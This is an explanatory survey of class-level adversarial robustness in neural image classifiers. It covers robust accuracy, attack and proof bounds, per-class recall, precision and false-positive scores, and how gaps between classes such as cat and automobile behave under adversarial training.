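# Class-level robustness of neural classifiers and its use in judging application risk

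## Classifiers, perturbed inputs and the usual robustness score

A neural classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Such programs read traffic signs for cars, sort medical scans and recognise objects in photographs. A classifier is robust to the extent that its answers stay correct when something such as fog, blur or deliberate tampering changes an input without changing its meaning. Researchers usually express robustness as one percentage for the whole classifier. Class-level robustness is robustness measured for each class separately. It matters because a classifier with a good overall percentage can still have a very poor one for stop signs or malignant tumours.

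### Scores and answers

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A classifier is a function f that takes this list, x, and returns a score f(x)_c for each class c. Its answer is the class with the highest score, and the answer is correct when it matches the input's true class.

Suppose a sign classifier scores a photograph 4.1 for "stop", 3.8 for "give way" and 0.5 for "no entry". Its answer is "stop", the label with the highest score, but the answer alone doesn't show how close the second-highest score was. A change to the photograph that lowers the "stop" score by 0.2 and raises the "give way" score by 0.2 changes the answer to "give way", by 4.0 to 3.9.

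### Adversarial examples and transformed inputs

A perturbation is any change to an input. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that extremely small perturbations, if well chosen, can make a classifier give a wrong answer. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to look for the smallest change that would cause an error, and they found one that was hard to see for every network and every image they tried. They used the term adversarial examples for inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the classifier gets them wrong.

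"Intriguing properties of neural networks" shows clearly, using images of handwritten digits, that the direction of a change to an input matters more than its size. With pixel values from 0 to 1, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of the answers were still right. When the changes were chosen to cause errors, none of the answers were right, even though the changes were only about one sixteenth as large as the noise.

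Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to many small changes adding up. Much of a network's computation behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs. If each of n inputs shifts by a small amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an ε of 0.031 and weights averaging 0.01 in size, the sum grows by about 0.95, more than enough to change the answer in the traffic sign example, although no single input has changed much. Random noise raises some terms and lowers others, so most of its effect cancels out. The same reasoning leads to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that needs little computation. It calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the classifier's error, then shifts every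 pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the basis of most later attacks, takes many smaller steps and after each one brings the image back within the permitted distance.

That permitted distance is usually measured in one of two ways. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. The l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible step is 1/255. If each value in a patch of four changes by 8 steps, the l∞ distance is 8/255, or about 0.031, and the l2 distance is √(4 × 8²)/255 = 16/255, or about 0.063. If instead one value changes by 16 steps and the other three stay the same, the l2 distance is unchanged but the l∞ distance doubles.

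The perturbation size, written ε, is the largest distance that a test allows. Under an l∞ limit of 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128, and every value in the image may change at once. If all 3,072 values in a small colour image changed by 8, the l2 distance would be about 1.74, well above the customary l2 limit of 0.5 for such images. An ε can therefore be interpreted only if the distance measure is also given. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's best-known leaderboard, that researchers choose these limits so that the true class should stay the same for every perturbation within them. They also acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general.

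Fog, blur, rotation and image compression also alter inputs, often by far more than 8 steps per value, but nobody chooses them to fool the classifier. A picture changed in this way is a transformed input. Doing well on either transformed inputs or attacks doesn't replace a test on the other. Croce and colleagues test against an attacker by looking for the worst perturbation within the limit, but for common image corruptions they average the accuracy over corruption types and severity levels. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, make the corresponding distinction between adversarial robustness and natural robustness, and argue that the intended use should decide which perturbations a test includes.

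### Robust accuracy, by attack and by proof

The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of all test inputs that the classifier still gets right under a stated perturbation. For transformed inputs the calculation is ordinary accuracy on the altered pictures. Against an attacker the requirement is stricter:

robust accuracy at ε = (test inputs answered correctly under every perturbation of size ε or less) ÷ (all test inputs)

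An input counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels the unaltered picture or any perturbed version of it within ε. At ε = 0, the score is the accuracy on unaltered pictures, which the literature calls clean or standard accuracy. As ε grows, the score can only fall or stay level.

The robustness score depends on how the classifier handles every permitted version of an input. Each of the input's 3,072 values can have up to 17 permitted settings, so nobody can test all the combinations. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact score is intractable in general, even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore look for an upper or lower bound on the score.

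An attack searches for a perturbation that makes the classifier mislabel an input. If it finds one, the failure is certain. If it finds none, either no such perturbation exists or the search was too weak to find it. The share of inputs that survive an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A proof uses the network's weights to calculate limits on how far the scores can move under any permitted perturbation. If the true class keeps the highest score throughout those limits, no attack of that size can succeed. If the calculation cannot establish this, the input may still be safe, because the calculated limits are often wider than the real ones. The share of inputs with a proof is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy.

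For one 2020 classifier on RobustBench's public leaderboard, attacks give an upper bound of 32.64% on robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound of 32.24%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.4 percentage points. Such a small gap is unusual. The developers trained this network to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. For networks that weren't trained to be verified, the lower bound is often far too low to be informative, so Croce and colleagues report only upper bounds.

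Upper bounds have also proved unreliable when the attack is weak. Some defences only hide the gradient, the directional information most attacks rely on, and look strong until someone attacks them differently. The original paper on one 2020 defence reported 52.4% robust accuracy. A standard set of attacks reduced that to 18.50%, and 30 restarts of one attack from the set reduced it to 7.40%.

AutoAttack is now the standard test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the inputs that the earlier attacks failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and differ in the measure of error they try to increase. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to a chosen wrong class. The fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses only the classifier's outputs, so hidden gradients do not stop it. AutoAttack has no settings to tune, which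 removes a common cause of accidentally inflated scores. The score it produces is still an upper bound on the classifier's true robustness.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. In an early form, Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the error on clean digits and the error on attacked ones. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. That attack was the single-step method, which many-step attacks have since replaced for both training and testing. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a closely related design. The adversarially trained classifiers were on average 7.6 percentage points less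 accurate on clean pictures in the most heavily used test, and 17.5 points less accurate in a harder test with 100 classes. These gaps are approximate, because about half of the comparisons relied on a related design when nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

### The test sets

Most of the evidence about class-level robustness comes from four collections of images.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Test images | Test images per class |
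|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, grey | 10 | 10,000 | 892 to 1,135 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | Larger photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, photographed from the road | 43 | 12,630 | 60 to 750 |

MNIST is the oldest and easiest of the four datasets. Its pictures are nearly pure black and white, so classifiers can tolerate much larger changes per pixel than on photographs, and an ε from MNIST is of little use for any other dataset. Most robustness research uses CIFAR-10, whose classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. ImageNet has several versions. The table lists the usual one for robustness tests, with its 50,000 validation images serving as the test set. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition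 Benchmark, is the only one of the four drawn directly from a safety-relevant application. Its classes are very unequal in size, roughly matching how often each sign appears on real roads.

### What one average hides

Robust recall is robust accuracy restricted to the inputs of one class. Overall robust accuracy is the average of the classes' robust recalls, each weighted by the number of test inputs in its class. If a classifier has ten equally common classes, with robust recall of 75% in nine and 15% in the tenth, its overall robust accuracy is (9 × 75 + 15) ÷ 10 = 69%. A second classifier with 69% in every class gets the same score, although the two would be very different for a person who depends on the tenth class.

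A weak class lowers the average less when there are more classes or when that class is rarer. If the class at 15% made up one test input in a hundred, the average would be 74.4%, and few people would notice. ImageNet has a thousand equally sized classes, so if one fell from 75% to zero, the average would drop by 0.075 percentage points, less than the difference between many neighbouring entries on a leaderboard.

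Leaderboards report average robustness across classes. RobustBench, which *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted framework in the area, ranks classifiers for CIFAR-10, its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100, and ImageNet. Each ranking fixes one distance and one ε. For CIFAR-10 these are l∞ with 8/255 or l2 with 0.5, and for ImageNet l∞ with 4/255. Each entry lists clean accuracy, robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the lowest robust accuracy any attack has achieved so far, the network design, the use of extra data and the place of publication, but no results for individual classes.

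The top classifier in the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 under l∞, from 2024, has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The bottom entry, an ordinary network trained without any defence, has 94.78% and 0.0%. The second-placed entry would lead on its AutoAttack figure of 75.28%, but a stronger attack cut its robust accuracy to 73.10%. CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test pictures in each of its 10 classes, so 73.71% means 2,629 failures, which could in principle include every picture in two classes. The real spread is surely milder, but readers cannot confirm that from the published number alone.

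These rankings have aged in some respects. When Bunzel surveyed them in July 2026, the newest entry was from 2024. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* (2024), the source of the leading entry, extrapolated from its experiments that existing methods would level off near 90% on CIFAR-10 even with unlimited computing power. Testing methods have changed less. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robust accuracy beside clean accuracy as the standard report, and in November 2026 *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) gave its main CIFAR-10 result as 50.45% under AutoAttack at 8/255, for a small network with a fast training method.

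Critics of the practice have mostly focused on weaknesses other than the lack of class-level results. *FastAT Benchmark* points out that the entries differ so much in network size, training budget and synthetic training data (300 million generated pictures for the leader) that a higher rank need not reflect a better training method. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to the use of a single ε. They measured the robust accuracy of 30 defended classifiers over a range of perturbation sizes and found that the ranking depends on ε. On CIFAR-10 under l2, 17 of the 20 classifiers moved by at least five places as ε varied. They propose ranking classifiers by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which removes the arbitrary choice of a single ε but still averages over classes.

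Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, object to the averaging and note that it affects both attack-based and provable scores. Robustness figures for each class are not hard to get. RobustBench offers many of its classifiers for download, and anyone who runs AutoAttack on one of them can sort the failures by true class without running more attacks. Croce and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced RobustBench and found that robustness varied widely from class to class.

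## Three things a class's robustness can mean

Calling a class robust can mean that an attacker struggles to make the classifier mislabel its inputs, to make the classifier give its label to other inputs, or to make the classifier mistake one particular class for another. If an attack makes a classifier label a deer as a cat, the classifier has missed a deer and its "cat" label has become less reliable. Counting an attack's successes by true class gives each class a score but leaves out which wrong labels the classifier gave. Researchers use the word "vulnerable" for weakness in any of the three senses, though a class can do well in one sense and badly in another.

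### The confusion matrix under attack

A confusion matrix is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. To build one for a classifier under attack, a tester runs the attack on every test input and records the classifier's answer to the perturbed version. The diagonal cells count the inputs classified correctly despite the attack, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. The example below uses invented numbers, with 100 images for each of three classes.

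| True class | Answer "deer" | Answer "cat" | Answer "car" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 40 | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Cat | 25 | 55 | 20 | 100 |
| Car | 2 | 8 | 90 | 100 |
| All | 67 | 113 | 120 | 300 |

The classifier gets 185 of the 300 images right, a robust accuracy of 61.7%, and makes 115 errors. Some researchers swap the rows and columns, putting the true classes in the columns. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) does this and defines the worst-class error as the largest column sum in a matrix that holds only errors. In the layout above, that is the largest row sum of errors, which is 60% for deer.

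### Pushing inputs out of a class

Robust recall is the robust accuracy of a single class, calculated by dividing the diagonal cell of the class's row by the row's total: 40% for deer, 55% for cat and 90% for car. Bosman, Münz and colleagues introduced the term in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* because accuracy refers to a whole test set and recall to a single class. They call the check on each input one-to-any verification. An input passes if no perturbation of size ε or less can change the answer to any wrong class, and robust recall is the share of a class's inputs that pass.

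Robust recall figures from different papers may not be comparable, because some researchers leave out inputs that the classifier gets wrong even without a perturbation. One of the three MNIST classifiers that Bosman and colleagues examined recognised only 82.9% of unaltered test images of the digit 8. If it still recognised 60% of all the eights under attack, its robust recall would be 60% with every eight in the denominator and 72% with the eights it had misread before the attack left out. The attack success rate, the usual score for attacks, has a similar problem. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of software that compares satellite images over time, warns that a low success rate against a class is no evidence of robustness if the class is rare or the software hardly recognises it even without an attack.

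Testers can also count the steps an attack needs to succeed. Sun, Xu and colleagues did this in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (2022) for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with up to 1,000 very small steps per image. For that network, the average number of steps for a class correlated with the class's robust accuracy.

### Pushing other inputs into a class

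Down the "cat" column there are 113 answers, of which 58 are wrong. An input of another class that receives the answer "cat" is a false positive for cat. Three scores describe how badly a class suffers from false positives, and they divide by different things:

- Precision under attack is the share of a class's answers that are correct, 55 ÷ 113 for cat.
- The false positive rate is the share of all inputs from other classes that end up in the class, 58 ÷ 200 for cat.
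- The Class False Positive Score (CFPS) is the share of all the classifier's errors that end up in the class, 58 ÷ 115 for cat.

| Class | Robust recall | Precision | False positive rate | CFPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 40.0% | 59.7% | 13.5% | 23.5% |
| Cat | 55.0% | 48.7% | 29.0% | 50.4% |
| Car | 90.0% | 75.0% | 15.0% | 26.1% |

Deer has the lowest recall, but cat has the lowest precision, and half of all errors are inputs misclassified as cat. Car has by far the best recall but slightly more false positives than deer.

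The CFPS comes from Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, who objected that earlier work ranked classes only by how many of their own images the classifier got right. Their formula is:

CFPS(c) = (inputs of other classes answered c) ÷ (all misclassified inputs)

The scores of all classes add up to 100%, so the CFPS shows how errors are distributed but not how many there are. A classifier that made only two errors, one of them into "cat", would have nearly the same score for cat as the classifier in the example. A class's own failures also count in the denominator of its score, although they can never count in the numerator. Deer accounts for 60 of the 115 errors, so its CFPS could not exceed 48%. With ten classes this effect is small. If errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a class responsible for 20% of them would score about 8.9%,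 and one responsible for 5% would score about 10.6%.

### Deer and cat in CIFAR-10

Medi and colleagues applied the score to six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, PreActResNet-18, WideResNet-70-16, DenseNet-169 and DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. On unaltered pictures, bird, deer and dog had the lowest accuracy in all six. Airplane and cat had the highest CFPS, and bird, deer and dog had comparatively low scores. Cat still had the highest CFPS under corruptions such as blur.

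They then attacked the classifiers with 20 steps of PGD at an l∞ limit of 8/255 and averaged the results into one confusion matrix. This attack was untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. Deer had the fewest correct answers of any class, and images from many other classes were misclassified as cat. They also tested a ResNet-50 at the much smaller limit of 2/255 with a targeted attack, which succeeds only if the classifier gives a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. This attack succeeded more often with cat as the target class than with deer. They concluded that deer images are misclassified most often under attack and that cat is the easiest class to push other images into.

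They suggest that pictures of cats vary widely, so the classifier learns a large, irregular region for "cat" that an attacker can reach from almost anywhere. They did not test this explanation. The targeted comparison also used only one network and one perturbation size.

One formula in the paper can mislead readers. Its "class-wise accuracy", as printed, is:

CWA(c) = (inputs of class c answered c + inputs of other classes not answered c) ÷ (all test inputs)

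The second term counts true negatives, such as a car that the classifier did not call a deer, so the result is not recall. In the invented example, the formula gives 71.0% for deer and 65.7% for cat, which makes cat the weakest class, although deer has the lowest recall. The formula can also hide a very weak class. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that never answered "deer" would score 90% for deer. The finding about deer under attack doesn't depend on this formula, because it comes from the diagonal of the confusion matrix, and CIFAR-10 has the same number of test images in every class. The paper's charts of class-wise accuracy are harder to interpret, since under the printed formula they would mix missed images of a class with false positives.

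Other work partly supports the result for cat. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) found that most errors under attack were predictions of "cat" for four CIFAR-10 networks designed by automated search, but that the errors of a standard network, WRN-28-10, were spread over the other classes. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) reports that after adversarial training, no class dominated the errors on ordinary photographs, but one did on hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths at each point. In aerial data from Pavia, several classes, especially bare soil, were misclassified as "meadows".

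It is less clear whether classes that are often predicted wrongly for other classes' images also tend to have their own images misclassified. In the network that Sun and colleagues trained, the classes that attracted more adversarial examples also had lower robust accuracy. Medi and colleagues, however, found low false positive scores for their three weakest classes. Sun and colleagues used training images and a single network, which may account for some of the disagreement.

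Handwritten digits show that a class can be hard to produce from other classes even when its own images are easy to turn into something else. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports attempts to turn each of 10,000 MNIST test images into all nine other digits by changing as few pixels as possible. About 97% of the 90,000 attempts succeeded with at most 14.5% of the pixels changed. Images of 1 and 7 were among the easiest to turn into other digits, yet other digits were very hard to turn into 1 or 7. The network had no defence, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but this contrast is hard to attribute to noise. More recent attacks also find large differences between target classes. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), an attack on a CIFAR-100 network succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road".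 On four other networks, the success rate for "road" was at most 26.5%.

### Turning one class into another

Each cell of the matrix describes one pair of true class and target class. The direction matters, since the attack turns half of the deer into cats but only a quarter of the cats into deer. Bosman and colleagues define one-to-one verification for this case. For an input of a given class and one target class, it finds the perturbation size up to which no perturbation can make the classifier output that target. They call the distribution of these sizes over many images a robustness distribution. An input passes the one-to-any check at ε exactly when it passes the one-to-one check against every wrong class. An input can therefore be safe from being classified as a stop sign at a perturbation size that easily gets it classified as something else.

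The cells of an ordinary attack matrix understate how easy a pair of classes is to confuse. An untargeted attack records only one wrong answer per image, usually the easiest to reach. In the example, the classifier labelled 10 deer as cars and 50 as cats, but an attacker aiming for cars might have got some of those 50 labelled as cars too. If the attack found every deer that could fail, the number that could be labelled as cars is between 10 and 60.

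Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, found evidence of this problem in 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attacks. Their untargeted attack, a version of PGD, produced errors in only a few cells of the matrix, but an empty cell may only mean that the attack never tried that wrong answer. They redesigned the attack, partly by adding random noise to the classifier's scores during the search so that it would explore more wrong answers. The redesigned attack beat the earlier ones on all 19 classifiers. The gain was usually below one percentage point, but for one classifier the noise alone cut robust accuracy from 18.13% to 7.54%.

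A targeted attack on every pair avoids the problem but takes more computation. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) defines its attack matrix this way, with the success rate from class i to class j in each cell. The 2015 digit study combined results from nine limits on the number of changed pixels into one "hardness" value per pair, roughly the average change needed across the range of success rates. It also found that most of the extra change needed for a hard pair went into moving the image out of its true class. After that, reaching the target took a similar amount of change for easy and hard pairs.

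A matrix for a single ε can miss errors that appear at other perturbation sizes. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018) describes an image of a 1 that the classifier read as a 7 after a single-step attack with a perturbation size of 0.1, and as an 8 at 0.2. In a targeted version of the attack, the classifier read an image of a 1 as an 8 at 0.1, a 7 at 0.15 and a 2 or 3 at 0.3, but never as a 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9, even at 0.4.

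The distinction between recall and precision matters more when the confusion between pairs of classes is lopsided. If a classifier mistook as many deer for cats as cats for deer, and the same held for every other pair, each class would have as many false positives as false negatives, so its recall and precision would be equal. Schwinn and colleagues found that their average confusion matrix was largely symmetric, with confusion concentrated in pairs such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports similar symmetry for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gap between a class's recall and precision is therefore probably smaller for many defended classifiers than in the invented example, but a tester has to compute both to find out.

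### Missed signs and false signs

The robust recall of "stop" is the relevant score when a car approaches a junction, where the danger is that it fails to recognise a stop sign. On a motorway, the danger is a false detection. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that a false stop sign can cause needless emergency stops in fast traffic, and a false 5 km/h limit on a highway can lead to rear-end collisions. Their attack uses patterns that look like logos or graffiti, printed on a billboard or the back of a vehicle. A confusion matrix built only from sign classes, such as those in GTSRB, cannot count this kind of false positive unless the tester adds a row for objects that are not signs.

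The system around the classifier can make one of these errors much more likely than the other. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. One likely reason is that many cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must then succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign needs to succeed only once. If an attack had a 50% chance of success at each of ten moments, independently, it would hide a real sign with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and create a false one with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 99.9%. For cars with this kind of memory, scores from single images overstate the danger of a missed sign and understate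 the danger of a false one.

In some applications, only mistaking one particular class for another matters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign. Bosman and colleagues note that mistaking a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign is far worse than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign, a difference that a cost matrix can express. The choice of score can also depend on the attacker's aim. The evaluation of *ARBITRA* (2026), a system that identifies hackers' techniques in written security reports, uses precision for attacks that insert false findings and recall for an attack that suppresses true ones.

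### Why precision depends on how common each class is

Recall is calculated within one class, so adding more images of other classes leaves it unchanged. Precision compares correct answers with false positives from all the other classes, and the number of false positives grows with the number of inputs that can cause them. Let R(k→c) be the share of class k's inputs that receive the answer c under attack, and let π_k be the share of class k among all inputs in use. Then:

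precision of c = π_c · R(c→c) ÷ Σ_k π_k · R(k→c)

Robust recall is R(c→c), which does not depend on π, so for cat it stays at 55% however common each class is. Precision does change. In the invented test, where the three classes are equally common, the precision of "cat" is 48.7%. If an application sees 100 cats, 100 deer and 800 cars, the same classifier under the same attack gives 55 correct "cat" answers and 114 wrong ones (50 deer and 64 cars), for a precision of 32.5%. With 100 cats, 500 deer and 400 cars, it gives 282 wrong ones (250 deer and 32 cars), and precision falls to 16.3% even though cats are no rarer than before.

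*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measured how large the resulting mistake can be for a detector that nobody was attacking. The detector's precision averaged 0.955 on two datasets where the class of interest made up 100% and 82% of cases, but was 0.183 on a third where the class made up 10.5%. A calculation from the detector's error rates and the lower frequency predicted 0.177.

The false positive rate, often recommended as the stable alternative, depends on class frequencies when there are three or more classes, because it pools the other classes together. For cat it is 12.7% in the application with mostly cars and 31.3% in the one with mostly deer. The CFPS changes as well, from 62% to 73%. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that, with only two classes, the false positive rate is as independent of class frequency as recall is. *A Closer Look at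 Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes a correction that recalculates precision as if all classes were equally common. This makes test sets comparable, but a user whose classes are not equally common still needs the formula above, with the application's own frequencies. The individual pair rates R(k→c) carry over from a test to an application, provided that the inputs within each class and the attack stay similar.

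Precision can also depend on which inputs an attacker perturbs and how often. The matrix describes the case where every input is perturbed, but an attacker who wants other animals classified as cats has no reason to alter pictures of real cats and would concentrate on the deer. If attacks are rare, most "cat" answers come from unaltered pictures, and precision in use stays close to its value without any attack.

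## How much classes differ under adversarial attack, and why

In classifiers adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, robust recall is usually 40 to 50 percentage points higher for the best class than for the worst. Several research groups, working partly independently, reported such gaps in 2020 and 2021. They broadly agree on the size of the gaps but not on the cause. The cause matters in practice because a weakness that comes from the images should recur in any classifier, while one that comes from the training might disappear if the classifier is trained differently.

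### One network before and after adversarial training

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained two PreAct-ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one on ordinary pictures and one with PGD adversarial training. They attacked both with PGD at an l∞ limit of 8/255. In the table, clean error is the share of a class's unaltered pictures that a network misclassifies, and the ratio column divides the adversarially trained network's clean error by the ordinary network's.

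| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Ratio | Robust recall, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 2.9 | 55.1% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 3.4 | 65.7% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 3.6 | 31.6% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 3.1 | 17.3% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 3.4 | 25.3% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 2.7 | 33.6% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 2.5 | 48.5% |
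| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 1.9 | 53.0% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 1.8 | 59.2% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 2.2 | 57.7% |

The ordinary network had a robust recall of zero in every class, so its classes did not differ under attack. Adversarial training raised robust recall to 65.7% for automobiles but only 17.3% for cats. The gap between the two classes also grew on unaltered pictures, from 9.5 to 28.7 points.

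Cat, dog, bird and deer have the highest clean error of all the classes in the ordinary network and the lowest robust recall after adversarial training. A tester could therefore have guessed the four weakest classes without running an attack, though not their order.

Xu and colleagues found similar gaps with a larger network, with l2 attacks and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits photographed from the street. Robust recall on SVHN ranged from 26.3% for the digit 8 to 61.2% for the digit 1. They also tried randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. This method makes it possible to prove robustness. Error was again high for cat and dog and low for automobile and ship. Because these results rest on proofs, a weak attack cannot explain the gap.

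### Other datasets, networks and attacks

*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* covers six datasets. The largest gap between two classes was about 6 points on MNIST, 40 to 50 points on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10 (another ten-class photograph collection), and up to 80 points on ImageNet. The paper plots only 12 randomly chosen classes for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so the largest gaps on those two datasets may be wider.

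On CIFAR-10, automobile was the most robust class and cat the least robust in all 20 combinations of four defences and five attacks. The gap between their robust recalls depended heavily on the attack. With PGD adversarial training, it was 19.4 points for perturbations transferred from a different network, 39.7 points under the single-step attack, and 46.3 points under PGD. Switching from the single-step attack to PGD lowered robust recall by 16.2 points for cat and 9.6 points for automobile.

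A weak attack therefore overstates robustness most for the weak classes. The same researchers modified PGD by multiplying the classifier's scores by a constant before computing the error, which gives the search a clearer direction when several classes have similar scores. The modified attack cut overall robust accuracy from 60.7% to 50.4% against one of the four defences. Horse lost 3.6 points, cat 16.9 and deer 24.9. The change made almost no difference overall against plain PGD adversarial training. The ranking of classes can also shift with the strength of the attack. On another of the defences, cat's accuracy was only 1.2 points below deer's after the modified attack, so it is less surprising that Medi and colleagues found deer weakest in their averaged results.

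In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the gaps between classes depend on the network. They fixed their protocol before running the experiments, which is unusual in this field and makes it harder to pick favourable results. For each network, they recorded how far each class's accuracy was above or below the average. They then compared these patterns across networks using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns have the same shape and 0 when they are unrelated.

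| Dataset | Similarity between networks of different design |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.64 |
| SVHN | about 0.84 on average |
| CIFAR-10 | above 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | above 0.83 |
| ImageNet | above 0.88 |

Changing the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had even less effect, with similarities above 0.97. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks also had similarities of 0.92 or more. All these figures are based on accuracy on unaltered pictures. They show that networks tend to be less accurate on the same classes, but are only indirect evidence that the same classes are easy to attack.

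Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, approached the subject from research on fairness and used the term robustness bias. A classifier is free of this bias only if every part of the dataset, whether a class or a subgroup of a population, is equally robust (*How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, 2022). Nanda, Dooley and colleagues use adversarial attacks and randomized smoothing to estimate each input's distance from the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Their definition does not depend on a single perturbation size, whereas the gaps that Xu and colleagues report hold only for the ε they tested.

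### Newer models

The networks in these studies are small by present standards. More recent work still finds gaps between classes, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on current models than its publication dates suggest. Shah and colleagues scored 17 CIFAR-10 classifiers in 2026, but most of those classifiers date from 2019 to 2021.

In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied newer networks, though on unaltered pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified every test picture in its best ImageNet class and 16% in its worst. They then ranked the 1,000 classes by accuracy and divided them into easy, medium and hard thirds.

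| Network, on ImageNet | Easy third | Medium third | Hard third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 88.5% | 74.1% | 52.6% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned | 91.4% | 78.4% | 57.0% |
| MAE ViT-B/16, fine-tuned | 94.5% | 83.9% | 62.7% |

CLIP, a vision-language model, learns by matching pictures with captions, and MAE learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures. Both pretraining methods raised accuracy in all three thirds, but the gap between the easy and hard thirds only narrowed from 35.9 points to 34.4 for CLIP and 31.8 for MAE. Part of each gap comes from sorting the classes by the same test results used to measure it, since a class with 50 test pictures can land in the hard third by bad luck.

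*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) reports that a new defence improved accuracy under PGD by 6.7% on average over ImageNet and its variants. This average doesn't show whether CLIP's hard classes are also its least robust ones.

### Does adversarial training widen the gap?

The increase is large when measured in percentage points. *Analysis and Applications* reports that on CIFAR-10, the variance of accuracy between classes is 28 times higher after adversarial training than after ordinary training, and the difference between the best and worst classes is five times higher. Xu and colleagues concluded that adversarial training makes hard classes even harder.

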